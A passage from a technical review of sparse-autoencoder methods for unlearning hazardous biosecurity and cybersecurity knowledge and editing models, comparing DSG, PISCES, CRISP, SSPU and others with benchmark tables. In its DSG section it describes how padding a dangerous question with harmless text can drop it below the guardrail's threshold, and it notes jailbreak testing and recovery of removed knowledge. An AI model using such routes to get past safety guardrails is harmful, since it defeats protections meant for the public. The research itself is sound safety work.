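The results on the two measures probably differ because a clamp acts only where a chosen feature is active. On most tokens of web text none of these features is active, so the edit leaves the model unchanged and the average loss hardly moves. RMU changes the weights, which affects every token a little. Exam questions use more technical language and contain four competing statements, and a clamp at one important word can change the answer. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the SAEs or the way of intervening would have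 to improve greatly for the approach to match fine-tuning.

They also found that Gemma-2b-it chose option A on 62 percent of questions after they applied RMU, compared with 25 percent before. Some of the drop in its score may therefore come from a fixed preference for one letter.

### Clamping on a condition

Later work kept the large negative clamp but tried to apply it in fewer places. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tested two variants on the base version of Gemma-2-2b, which has no chat training. Clamp Prime raises the threshold slightly above zero, so the faintest activations no longer trigger the edit. Refusal Clamp uses the biology features only as a trigger. When any of them exceeds 0.05, it clamps to −500 one other feature, automatically labeled as related to refusing requests.

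| | WMDP biosecurity accuracy | MMLU accuracy, selected subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

These figures cover all 1,273 questions, without the filter for answers that survive reordering. Khoriaty and colleagues combined the two columns into one score. For each test they computed the share of above-chance accuracy that survives the edit,

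$$R = \min\left(1,\ \frac{a_{\text{edited}} - 0.25}{a_{\text{original}} - 0.25}\right)$$

and then multiplied $R$ on MMLU by $1 - R$ on WMDP. Refusal Clamp scored 0.82, RMU 0.81 and Clamp Prime 0.80. Those differences are too small to rank the methods, and the score hides a real choice: RMU cost nothing on MMLU, whereas Refusal Clamp lost 3.6 points to get 4.3 points lower on WMDP. The comparison was also slightly uneven. Khoriaty and colleagues chose their features by contrasting hazardous with harmless biology, but gave RMU Wikipedia text as its retain set. They acknowledge that this probably inflates their own score a little on subjects close to biology.

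The success of Refusal Clamp is hard to explain as removal of knowledge, because the feature it changes is unrelated to biology. If the feature's label is right, setting it to a large negative value should make the model less likely to refuse, yet accuracy fell almost to chance. Khoriaty and colleagues searched for a string of characters that would make the edited models answer one question correctly, but both Refusal Clamp and RMU kept producing gibberish. They took the failure against RMU as a sign that their attack was too weak, since stronger attacks are known to defeat established methods.

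### DSG step by step

Muhamed and colleagues took the condition from single tokens to whole texts. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), starts from a set $S$ of about 20 features, which it selects by mean squared activation. For a text $x$ with $T$ tokens, it then computes the share of tokens at which at least one selected feature is active:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, j \in S : f_j(h_t) > 0\right]$$

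Muhamed and colleagues compute this share for every text in the retain set and set the threshold $\tau$ at the 95th percentile. If a new input's share is above $\tau$, DSG sets every selected feature to a large negative value, usually −500, at every token. Otherwise, DSG does not intervene.

Suppose the threshold comes out at 0.10. A history question of 80 tokens, 3 of which activate a selected feature, has a share of about 0.04, and DSG leaves it alone. Farrell's clamp would have altered those 3 tokens. A virology question of the same length with 24 such tokens has a share of 0.30. DSG then clamps all 20 features at all 80 tokens, including the 56 where none of them was active. Wherever the features are off, the change to the activation vector is exactly

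$$h'_t - h_t = -500 \sum_{j \in S} v_j$$

which is the same vector every time. If the 20 directions lie nearly at right angles to one another, its length is about $500\sqrt{20}$, or 2,236. Within a flagged text, then, DSG is closer to adding one fixed direction than to clamping features where they occur.

The threshold is set to flag 5 percent of the retain set. How often it flags other harmless text depends on how much that text resembles Wikipedia. Muhamed and colleagues compared the distributions of $\rho$ using total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The distance was 0.38 between Wikipedia and MMLU, and 0.90 between Wikipedia and the WMDP biosecurity questions. At a distance of 0.38, DSG could in principle flag up to 43 percent of MMLU questions, but the small loss of accuracy on MMLU suggests the true figure is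 much lower.

They also prove that a threshold on $\rho$ catches the largest possible share of forget texts for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that the odds of a text belonging to the forget set never fall as $\rho$ rises. The proof covers only the decision to intervene, not the clamp's effect on the model.

The length of a text also affects the decision. In a short prompt, two or three stray activations make up a large share, so false alarms are more likely. Padding can also hide a dangerous question. If 20 of the question's 40 tokens activate a selected feature, its share is 0.50. If the question comes after 400 tokens of harmless text, of which only 8 activate a selected feature, the share falls to 28 in 440, or 0.06, below the threshold in the example.

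### DSG's results on WMDP and MUSE

For the main comparison, Muhamed and colleagues tried many settings for each method and reported the setting with the lowest WMDP accuracy among those that kept at least 99 percent of the original MMLU accuracy. They used the filtered questions, so the unedited model scores 100 percent on every test.

| Method | WMDP biosecurity | MMLU after that edit | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU after that edit |
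|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues' clamp | 59.22% | 99.03% | 52.73% | 99.19% |
| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% | 88.00% | 99.19% |
| DSG | 29.64% | 99.34% | 26.74% | 99.73% |

DSG brought accuracy close to the 25 percent expected from guessing in both subjects. Four other methods that change the weights, including gradient ascent, left biosecurity accuracy at about 95 percent or higher under the same limit on damage. The tuning did not favour DSG, since the search covered up to 280 combinations of settings for RMU and 48 for DSG. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that RMU may have done poorly on cybersecurity because the forget set for that subject was small.

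On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations graded by GPT-4, the model with DSG scored 7.78 and the unedited model 7.36, with a standard deviation of 0.16 over five runs. An edit that leaves most conversations unaffected should not change the score, so the improvement needs an explanation.

MUSE, a benchmark for removing specific documents, is a harder test because its forget and retain sets resemble each other. In MUSE News, both sets are BBC articles. In MUSE Books, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about them. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2b-it on each corpus so that the model had something specific to forget, then applied DSG.

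| | News, before | News, with DSG | Books, before | Books, with DSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word recall of the forget set | 21.15 | 11.80 | 15.80 | 8.73 |
| Knowledge of the forget set | 29.51 | 0.44 | 33.90 | 1.79 |
| Knowledge of the retain set | 26.78 | 25.65 | 35.28 | 37.10 |
| Privacy leakage (acceptable from −5% to 5%) | −88.16% | 12.08% | −98.80% | −23.18% |

DSG removed almost all knowledge of the forget set, while knowledge of the closely related retain set stayed nearly the same or rose. Word-for-word recall fell by less than half. DSG also missed the acceptable range for privacy leakage on both Books and News. This measure uses an attack that tries to tell whether the model was trained on a given text. On Books, the value was strongly negative, which means the forgotten texts could still be recognized as training data. On News, it was strongly positive because the model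 did conspicuously worse on the forgotten texts than on texts it had never seen, which also reveals that it was trained on them. DSG therefore can't help someone prove that their data has left the model.

Gradient ascent landed in the acceptable range on Books, but it also erased 98 percent of the knowledge the model was meant to keep. However, the comparison looks harsher on such methods than it should. According to the paper's appendix, Muhamed and colleagues evaluated each competing method at the first epoch, or pass through the training data, in which this knowledge fell below 90 percent of its original level. For gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, that was the second epoch on News, when 71 percent of the knowledge had been lost. An earlier checkpoint might have kept more of it.

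DSG stayed stable when Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the News forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens and when they made four successive removal requests. Gradient-based methods deteriorated with each request because every new round of training started from an already damaged model. A run-time edit avoids this because it changes only the list of features and the threshold, not the weights.

### Is it a topic detector attached to a disruption?

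Farrell and colleagues raised this objection about their own method. Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai had found that subtracting a single direction from the model's activations restores much of the knowledge RMU seems to remove. This suggested that RMU trains the model to detect dangerous prompts and then disrupt its own computation by adding a large vector. Clamping SAE features could work the same way. The encoder would detect the subject, and clamping would push the activations so far that later layers could not process them. The knowledge would remain intact, and the choice of direction would matter little.

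The control with random directions supported the objection in Gemma-2b-it, the model in which feature 9163 had flipped the answer about bats, but not in Gemma-2-2b-it. An unrelated direction also worked in Refusal Clamp. So it is sometimes enough to detect when to intervene and then disrupt the model, though the result for Gemma-2-2b-it shows that the specific direction can contribute to the effect.

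DSG is more open to the objection than either, since it explicitly classifies the text and then clamps at every token. Muhamed and colleagues ran ablations, removing or varying one part of the method at a time. With the same features but no classifier, clamps stronger than −100 still removed the hazardous knowledge, but MMLU accuracy dropped. With the classifier, MMLU stayed above 99 percent. DSG therefore does little damage on unrelated subjects mainly because the classifier limits when it clamps, not because the clamp is precise.

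Without the classifier, and at equal clamp strengths, features chosen by squared activation brought WMDP accuracy 8 percent lower on average than features chosen by how often they were active. But the features serve as both triggers and directions, so the better features may only have been better triggers. WMDP accuracy dropped sharply at a clamp strength of −25 but barely changed between −100 and −500. This plateau is consistent with the model's computation having broken down as far as it can, but also with a complete block on the relevant knowledge.

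In another experiment, Muhamed and colleagues used no forget set. Instead, they searched the labels on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, for "biology" and "cybersecurity" and took the 20 best matches for each. Of the nine thresholds they tried, the best ones, 60 percent for biology and 20 percent for cybersecurity, outperformed both RMU and Farrell's clamp. This is good evidence that labels can be useful. It also means that a general biology detector can do well on the biosecurity test even though it can't tell dangerous questions from harmless ones.

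The MMLU check could not reveal that problem because it omitted the harmless subject closest to each target, where a topic detector would cause damage. Muhamed and colleagues left biology out of the check for the biosecurity edit, and for the cybersecurity edit they replaced computer science with biology. Of the four subjects in the biosecurity check, human aging was the closest to biology, and it had the lowest score after the DSG edit, at 97.62 percent.

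The News results count against the simplest version of the objection. DSG removed knowledge of one set of BBC articles and kept nearly all knowledge of another set from the same source. A detector that recognises only broad topics could not have separated the two sets, so the selected features must respond to something more specific, such as particular people or events. The results still don't show what the clamp does once the detector triggers it. The clearest test would be to keep DSG's trigger but clamp random directions instead.

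On present evidence, DSG is best understood as a guardrail, the word its developers use. A company that hosts a model and wants it to stop answering questions about pathogens may not care whether the knowledge is gone or just unreachable, but it could also put an ordinary classifier in front of the model and return a refusal. Both methods leave the knowledge in the weights. When Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on the forbidden questions, accuracy slowly recovered even with the clamp running.

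### Dictionaries trained for the target

DSG compensates for features that are active on too many texts by adding a classifier. Zehavi and colleagues went after the features themselves. They argue that the usual SAE training objective works against narrow targets. If an activation is a sum of uncorrelated components, one for each concept, then the reconstruction loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_j E_j\,(1 - C_j)$$

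where $E_j$ is the average squared length, or energy, of concept $j$'s component and $C_j$ is the fraction of it that the SAE captures. In one layer of a small Qwen model, they found that the three strongest background directions carried about 329 times as much energy as the three strongest directions left in the forget texts after removing that background. At that ratio, capturing one more percent of the background improves the loss about three times as much as capturing the whole target. Some of the imbalance may come from the massive activations that Delisle and Tan described in other Qwen models, but the incentive is the same whatever the cause.

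Their method, SCALPEL, adds a term to the loss that rewards separation. They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, on which they first fine-tuned the models. For each author to be forgotten, they produced many rewritten versions of the facts using 16 templates, and translated these into French, Spanish or German and back. Names, dates and titles stayed fixed while the wording changed. For each token $i$ about an author, the new term is

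$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{A_i^+}{A_i^+ + A_i^-}$$

Here $A_i^+$ sums the similarity between that token's feature activations and those of other tokens about the same author, and $A_i^-$ does the same for tokens from the retain set and Wikipedia. Training lowers $\ell_i$ by making the features for one author similar across all the rewritten versions and different from the background. The dictionary has one block of features for what the texts share and another for what distinguishes the targets, and the edit uses only the second block.

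At run time, SCALPEL subtracts the contribution of the selected features, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives zero ablation, and $\alpha = 6$ scales the contribution by −5. No classifier limits when this happens, so precision depends on the features being inactive on unrelated text. Zehavi and colleagues measured this by dividing a feature's average activation on the target author by its average on the background. For the five best features, the ratio averaged 1.9 in an ordinary SAE, 4.0 in an SAE with only the contrastive term added, and 24.5 in SCALPEL. In separate tests of 50 feature-author pairs, features with higher ratios removed more knowledge for the same damage, with some exceptions. The ratio doesn't reflect a feature's direction, so two features with equal ratios can affect the output quite differently.

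In three models of about 1 to 2 billion parameters, removing knowledge of the chosen authors with the ordinary SAE also removed much of the model's general usefulness. SCALPEL did clearly better and was competitive with RMU and gradient difference, but did not clearly beat them. This supports the diagnosis that ordinary dictionaries are poorly suited to narrow targets. However, SCALPEL gives up one of the main attractions of feature-based editing, the ability to use one SAE for many edits, because its dictionary is trained on texts about the chosen authors and each new removal request requires more training. The models had also learned about these authors through recent fine-tuning on a uniform set of questions, and facts learned from scattered mentions in pretraining may be harder to isolate.

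### Removing objects and people from image generators

The same operations work in text-to-image models, where side effects are easy to see. SAeUron, which Bartosz Cywiński and Kamil Deja published in 2025, trains an SAE on activations inside the image-generating network, picks the features most specific to a concept and multiplies them by a negative number. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) combined SAeUron's way of choosing features with his own editing formula and applied them to SDXL-Turbo, a fast image model. After the edit, a classifier failed to recognise the target object in 93.7 percent of the images that should have shown it, and still recognised the correct object in 98.3 percent of the others.

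Finding those features and the right strength took about 250 quadrillion arithmetic operations per concept, because the search generates and scores images at each setting. Baker developed a search that instead trains simple classifiers on stored activations and needs about 28 trillion operations, roughly 9,000 times fewer. With the strength also set automatically, removal was much weaker than with the original search, succeeding in 67.6 percent of cases.

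Related concepts cause the same problem in diffusion models as in language models. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, show that removing "dogs in cartoon style" with SAeUron also degrades flowers in cartoon style, because the two share features. Like SCALPEL, their method trains the SAE with a contrastive loss that separates such combinations of object and style.

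Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, tried to remove one public figure from Stable Diffusion 1.4 while keeping similar ones, such as Joe Biden after removing Barack Obama. Their SAE sits in the part of the model that reads the prompt. At each token position $t$, they compute a direction $d_t$ of length one in the space of feature activations, pointing from the average for other prompts, $\mu_t$, towards the average for prompts that name the target. They then measure how far the current feature activations $z_t$ go in that direction and subtract up to that amount:

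$$z'_t = z_t - s\,\max\left((z_t - \mu_t)\cdot d_t,\ 0\right) d_t, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

At full strength, $s = 1$, this edit returns the token to the level of ordinary prompts along that direction. It leaves a token unchanged if the token shows no sign of the target. Farrell's clamp, by contrast, pushed activations far past zero, with almost the same force whether they were weak or strong. The gentler edit may be enough here because the image generator receives the prompt only through the text encoder, so a name blocked there has few other ways to reach the generator.

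Shivam and colleagues removed eight celebrities from the model, one at a time, and compared the resulting faces with those the unedited model drew for the same prompts. Similarity averaged 0.16 for the person removed and 0.76 for similar people. These averages exclude images in which the software found no face, which made up 20.8 percent of the target images and 3.4 percent of the others. Some of the celebrities are also a weak test of removal because the unedited model drew them inconsistently.

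They then ran the same bounded edit on the text encoder's activations without an SAE. That version erased the targets slightly better, scoring 0.399 against 0.387 on their measure of erasure. But the faces of similar people kept only 0.722 of their similarity, compared with 0.848 when the edit used SAE features.

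## Writing the edit into the weights

Anyone who downloads the weights of an open model can run it without its run-time edit. Writing the edit into the weights prevents this, and the encoder no longer has to run at every token. But the edit then lacks the separate classifier that kept DSG from acting on harmless texts, so the model's own computation has to limit the edit to its target.

### How PISCES rewrites a neuron's output

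PISCES calculates new weights directly, without training the model. It uses the fact that an MLP block's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, r_i$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $x$, and $r_i$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues treat these vectors as the rows of the output matrix (other descriptions transpose the matrix and call them columns), and PISCES rewrites some of these rows.

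To find the rows that carry a concept, Gur-Arieh and colleagues take an SAE trained on the outputs of MLP blocks and apply it to single rows, which it never met in training. They justify this by pointing out that every output is a linear combination of rows, so the rows lie in the space the SAE learned from. The reason is easier to see for one feature. PISCES multiplies a row by the encoder's matrix, so if $w_j$ holds the encoder weights of feature $j$, its reading on row $i$ is $w_j \cdot r_i$, and

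$$w_j \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,(w_j \cdot r_i)$$

A feature's reading on the whole output is therefore the sum of its readings on the rows, each multiplied by the activation of that row's neuron. A row with a high reading raises the feature's total whenever its neuron has a positive activation. The equation leaves out the encoder's bias and ReLU, so the SAE may not separate concepts as cleanly in one row as in a whole output.

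Once the editor has chosen a set of features by the tokens they promote, PISCES finds each feature's highest reading on any row, $m_j = \max_i (w_j \cdot r_i)$. It edits a row if at least one chosen feature satisfies

$$w_j \cdot r_i \ge \tau\, m_j$$

with a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1. In each row that passes, it replaces the reading of every chosen feature that met the condition with $-\mu\, m_j$, where $\mu$ sets the strength of the edit. The decoder then rebuilds the row from the full list of readings, and the result takes the old row's place in the model.

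Suppose a feature for guns has readings of 8, 5 and 1 on three rows. With $\tau = 0.5$, PISCES edits the first two rows, and with $\mu = 1$ it sets the reading on both to −8. If an input activates the three neurons at 2, 1 and 1, the original rows contribute $16 + 5 + 1 = 22$ to the feature. The edited rows contribute $-16 - 8 + 1 = -23$, so the same input now suppresses the feature instead of promoting it.

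An edited row has no effect while its neuron is inactive, so this method doesn't need the classifier that DSG used to decide when to intervene. But the edit applies to everything the neuron responds to. If one of the three neurons also responds to sports equipment, the edited row will push the model away from guns in a text about tennis, though this probably matters little.

Reconstruction error matters more here than with a careful run-time clamp, which keeps the original activation vector and adds only a difference. A rebuilt row loses whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the threshold partly because these small errors accumulate when they edit many rows. Across the eleven concepts they tested on Gemma-2-2B-it, concepts with more selected features tended to have lower MMLU scores after the edit, with a correlation of −0.64. Removal tended to be more complete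 when features aligned better with the concept, with a correlation of −0.72 between alignment and the accuracy left on the concept. Eleven concepts are too few to estimate either correlation well.

### PISCES against MEMIT, AlphaEdit, ELM and RMU

The eleven concepts include Harry Potter, guns, golf, baseball and uranium. For each one, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had an OpenAI model write 50 open-ended questions and a Google model judge the answers. They wrote similar questions about related subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* and Marvel for Harry Potter, and used 50 everyday tasks to check whether the edited model still followed instructions coherently. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each method and compared them on separate validation questions. All scores below are percentages of the unedited model's score.

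| Model and method | Target concept (lower is better) | Neighbouring subjects | MMLU | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 49.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 99.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 99.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-it, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 88.5 |
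| Llama-3.1-8B-it, AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-it, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-it, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-it, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU are practically tied. PISCES left 7.7 percent of the original accuracy and RMU 8.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence intervals of nearly 3 points either way, and they differ by less than a point on every other measure. On Gemma, PISCES has a real advantage, but its size depends on which method it is compared with. Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise its 30-point lead over ELM on neighbouring subjects, because ELM came closest to PISCES in removing the target. PISCES leads RMU by only 7 points on the same measure, with intervals of about 5 points on each score.

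MEMIT and AlphaEdit did badly on most measures, which is unsurprising because they change only the facts an editor lists. To erase the concept of uranium with them, an editor would have to list every fact the model knows about uranium. The test also put RMU and ELM at some disadvantage, since both learn from a forget set and had only the Wikipedia article on each concept. PISCES needs no forget set, but a person checked its features.

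PISCES changes only MLP weights. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite evidence that attention heads also store some knowledge, which PISCES leaves unchanged.

### Fine-tuning guided by features

CRISP edits the weights by fine-tuning. After choosing the SAE features to suppress, Ashuach and colleagues train LoRA matrices so that the model stops activating those features on texts about the target. The finished model runs without the SAE.

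The loss has three parts. For the chosen features $S$, the unlearning loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in D_{\text{forget}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{i \in S}\left[f_i(h_t) + \lambda\, c_t\right]$$

where $f_i(h_t)$ is the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$ and $c_t$ is the average activation of all the features in the dictionary at that token. The first term suppresses the chosen features. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, pushes down the activity of the whole dictionary on the forget set, so the loss isn't as selective as a list of target features suggests.

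The retention loss keeps the activations on the retain set close to those of the original model, $h_t^0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in D_{\text{retain}}} \left\|h_t - h_t^0\right\|^2$$

The coherence loss has the same form but applies to the final layer, on 20 sentences per subject that Ashuach and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write. Training minimises a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{coherence}}$$

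On the forget set, RMU pushes the entire activation vector towards a random target, whereas CRISP mostly lowers the activations of selected features. CRISP should therefore preserve more of the information the model needs to write an intelligible sentence about viruses.

Ashuach and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, trying 200 combinations of settings for each method. They measured removal with WMDP questions, and damage to related knowledge with MMLU questions on high school and college biology or computer science. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the edited models' text from 0 to 2 for fluency and for whether it dealt with the concept in the prompt.

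| Subject, model and method | WMDP (lower is better) | Related subjects | MMLU | Fluency | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, Llama, unedited | 68.29% | 76.81% | 61.15% | 1.24 | 1.77 |
| ELM | 41.44% | 62.17% | 55.31% | 0.25 | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.54% | 67.75% | 59.50% | 0.56 | 1.58 |
| CRISP | 30.93% | 74.13% | 60.28% | 0.77 | 1.58 |
| Biosecurity, Gemma, unedited | 55.26% | 55.27% | 46.30% | 1.07 | 1.78 |
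| ELM | 27.80% | 40.54% | 35.80% | 0.14 | 1.20 |
| RMU | 27.79% | 48.77% | 42.77% | 0.76 | 1.63 |
| CRISP | 29.67% | 54.45% | 46.33% | 0.92 | 1.63 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama, unedited | 40.95% | 54.00% | 61.15% | 1.27 | 1.43 |
| ELM | 30.78% | 53.00% | 58.56% | 0.99 | 1.40 |
| RMU | 33.70% | 55.00% | 61.15% | 0.68 | 1.23 |
| CRISP | 29.38% | 53.00% | 58.86% | 1.14 | 1.49 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma, unedited | 33.90% | 39.00% | 46.30% | 1.05 | 1.46 |
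| ELM | 28.87% | 29.00% | 38.71% | 0.76 | 1.36 |
| RMU | 28.67% | 36.00% | 44.79% | 0.64 | 1.23 |
| CRISP | 27.26% | 38.00% | 46.26% | 0.81 | 1.28 |

The biosecurity results are the best evidence for CRISP. On Gemma, CRISP removed slightly less hazardous knowledge than RMU, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary biology by less than a point, while RMU lowered it by 6.5 points. On Llama, CRISP removed more than RMU and also preserved more accuracy on ordinary biology. These results directly test precision because ordinary biology is harmless but closely related to the removed material, and the MMLU check for DSG left it out.

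We can conclude less from the cybersecurity results. Gemma started at 33.9 percent, only 9 points above guessing, which leaves little to remove. On Llama, RMU kept all of the model's MMLU accuracy while CRISP lost 2.3 points, and RMU also scored higher on computer science. All the computer science scores are whole percentages, which suggests the test has about 100 questions, so a two-point gap is probably a difference of two questions.

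CRISP's output was more fluent than RMU's in all four settings. Given the opening "Viral replication requires host cells", the Llama model edited with CRISP went on to explain how viruses use proteins. The RMU version produced garbled repetition, and the ELM version refused to discuss the subject. Part of CRISP's advantage over RMU may come from the coherence sentences, since RMU's loss has no coherence term. CRISP still made Llama's writing about biology noticeably worse, lowering its fluency from 1.24 to 0.77.

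Training can also lower a loss on feature activations without removing the knowledge. It could move the information into directions that the encoder doesn't detect, and the chosen features would then appear inactive. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that information may persist in distributed form, and they leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.

### Steering fine-tuning with subspaces

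SSPU (SAE-guided subspace projection unlearning) uses features in two places in the training loss. In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) rank features by squared activation, much as DSG does. They collect the directions of the features most active on the forget set and, separately, those of the least active. From each collection they compute a set of perpendicular unit vectors, $U_{\text{rel}}$ for the relevant directions and $U_{\text{irr}}$ for the irrelevant ones.

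At each training step they draw a random vector $q$, keep only the part inside the irrelevant subspace and rescale it to a fixed length $\gamma$:

$$c = \gamma\, \frac{U_{\text{irr}} U_{\text{irr}}^{\top} q}{\left\|U_{\text{irr}} U_{\text{irr}}^{\top} q\right\|}$$

The unlearning loss pulls activations on the forget set towards $c$. That is close to RMU, except that RMU's random target can point anywhere, including partly along directions that matter for the subject. SSPU also has the usual loss on the retain set and a penalty on the weight changes:

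$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \sum_p \left\| \left(I - U_{\text{rel}} U_{\text{rel}}^{\top}\right)(p - p_0) \right\|^2$$

where $p_0$ is a weight's original value. This penalises any part of a change that lies outside the relevant subspace.

The two constraints are looser than they seem. Wang and colleagues build the relevant and irrelevant subspaces separately, so nothing makes them perpendicular, although they describe the irrelevant subspace as perpendicular to everything relevant. They also use 1,024 features. A subspace built from that many directions can span 44 percent of the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b-it's activation vectors, so confining a weight change to it rules out only about half of those dimensions.

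On the WMDP cybersecurity questions, accuracy was 3.22 percent lower with SSPU than with RMU, the best of the other methods. Wang and colleagues also rewrote questions as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, using disguised wording, role-play, contrary instructions and stories. Accuracy under these prompts was 2.83 percent lower with SSPU than with RMU and 13.59 percent lower than with a run-time SAE edit. The comparison with RMU is the fairer measure of what the subspaces add. The run-time baseline steered just one feature in the main comparison, for terms related to cyber threats, so its result is weak evidence about run-time edits in general.

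### A direct edit in image classifiers

Outside language models, it is easier to see what an edit to a weight matrix can do when few layers follow it. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained SAEs on the last activations of two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, just before the matrix that turns activations into scores for each class. If $d_j$ is the size of a feature's direction along coordinate $j$ and $W_{ij}$ is the weight from that coordinate to class $i$, SALVE suppresses the feature by setting

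$$W'_{ij} = W_{ij}\,\max\left(0,\ 1 - \alpha\,|d_j|\right)$$

Changing the minus sign to a plus amplifies the feature. The edit shrinks the weights on the coordinates that the feature uses most. Because it ignores the sign of $d_j$, it doesn't remove the feature's direction itself, and two features that use the same coordinates with opposite signs would produce the same edit.

Flovik can calculate how strong an edit a given image can withstand. For an activation vector $x$ and a weak edit, the score of class $i$, leaving out its bias, is

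$$z_i(\alpha) = \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j - \alpha \sum_j |d_j|\, W_{ij}\, x_j$$

Setting this to zero gives the critical strength

$$\alpha_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j}{\sum_j |d_j|\, W_{ij}\, x_j}$$

A low value means the class relies heavily on the feature's coordinates. In tests, accuracy on a class stayed steady as $\alpha$ rose, then dropped abruptly once $\alpha$ passed a critical point.

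Suppressing the dominant feature for churches brought ResNet-18's accuracy on churches close to zero and hardly affected the other nine classes. A version of ROME adapted for images did about equally well, as did run-time steering with the same feature. The result on this task therefore doesn't show that SALVE's feature-based weight edit is more precise than these simpler approaches. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, more classes shared features and the side effects were larger.

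Suppressing a feature for towers had less predictable effects. The feature was active on churches and on old, column-shaped petrol pumps, but suppressing it reduced accuracy mainly on petrol pumps, presumably because the classifier can also recognise churches by their windows and steeples. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly. Flovik could tell from the label what the feature responded to, but not which classes depended on it.

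### A rank-one edit in a physics model

In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (November 2026) compared an SAE-guided weight edit with fine-tuning on a flaw whose cause they had traced. Their model, OmniLearned, analyses jets, the sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. One of its tasks is to tell jets produced by W bosons from ordinary background. Adding a particle with almost no energy should barely change a sound classifier's output, but when the researchers added one photon carrying 0.1 percent of a jet's momentum, the share of W jets the model selected fell from 80 to 54 percent.

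The trouble came from mixing datasets in training. In one dataset, the simulated detector recorded no photons below about 0.85 GeV, while another included weaker ones. The model had learned to treat a weak neutral particle as a sign that a jet came from the second dataset. Adding one such photon to a jet cut the probability the model gave to the correct dataset from 99 to 1.5 percent.

Three attention heads were mostly responsible for detecting these particles. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 features at the input of each head. At the most important head, one feature was active on every weak neutral particle they added and on 99 percent of those in the second dataset. It was active on only 0.8 percent of the neutral particles that the first dataset normally contains, a cleaner separation than features provide for most concepts in a language model.

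They then removed the feature's direction from the matrix that the head uses to decide which particles to attend to. For a matrix $W$ and a direction $u$ of length one, this amounts to

$$W' = W - (W u)\,u^{\top}$$

The edited matrix sends $u$ to zero and gives the same output as before for any input perpendicular to $u$. The change is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row of numbers, so it has far fewer free parameters than the matrix being edited.

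| Method, smallest model | Response to weak particles that remains | W jets selected with an added photon | Response to real physical changes | Parameters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 1 | 54% | 1 | 0 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.06 | 79% | 0.90 | 63,240 |
| SAE edit | 0.11 | 78% | 0.78 | 1,533 |
| Edit by an AI agent | 0.05 | 79% | 1.01 | 10,122 |

The SAE edit changed the fewest parameters but disturbed the model most. The model's response to real differences between jets, such as how widely the particles spread, fell to 78 percent of the original, compared with 90 percent after fine-tuning. Counting changed weights is therefore a poor way to measure precision. Accuracy on unmodified jets is also a poor measure, since it fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point despite this damage.

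The SAE edit did better than fine-tuning on another test. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a new component on top of each repaired model to predict a jet's mass. With the unedited model, one weak photon changed the prediction by an average of 10.6 GeV. The average change was 1.1 GeV after the SAE edit and 5.0 GeV after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had repaired the outputs it was trained on more thoroughly than the internal representation behind them.

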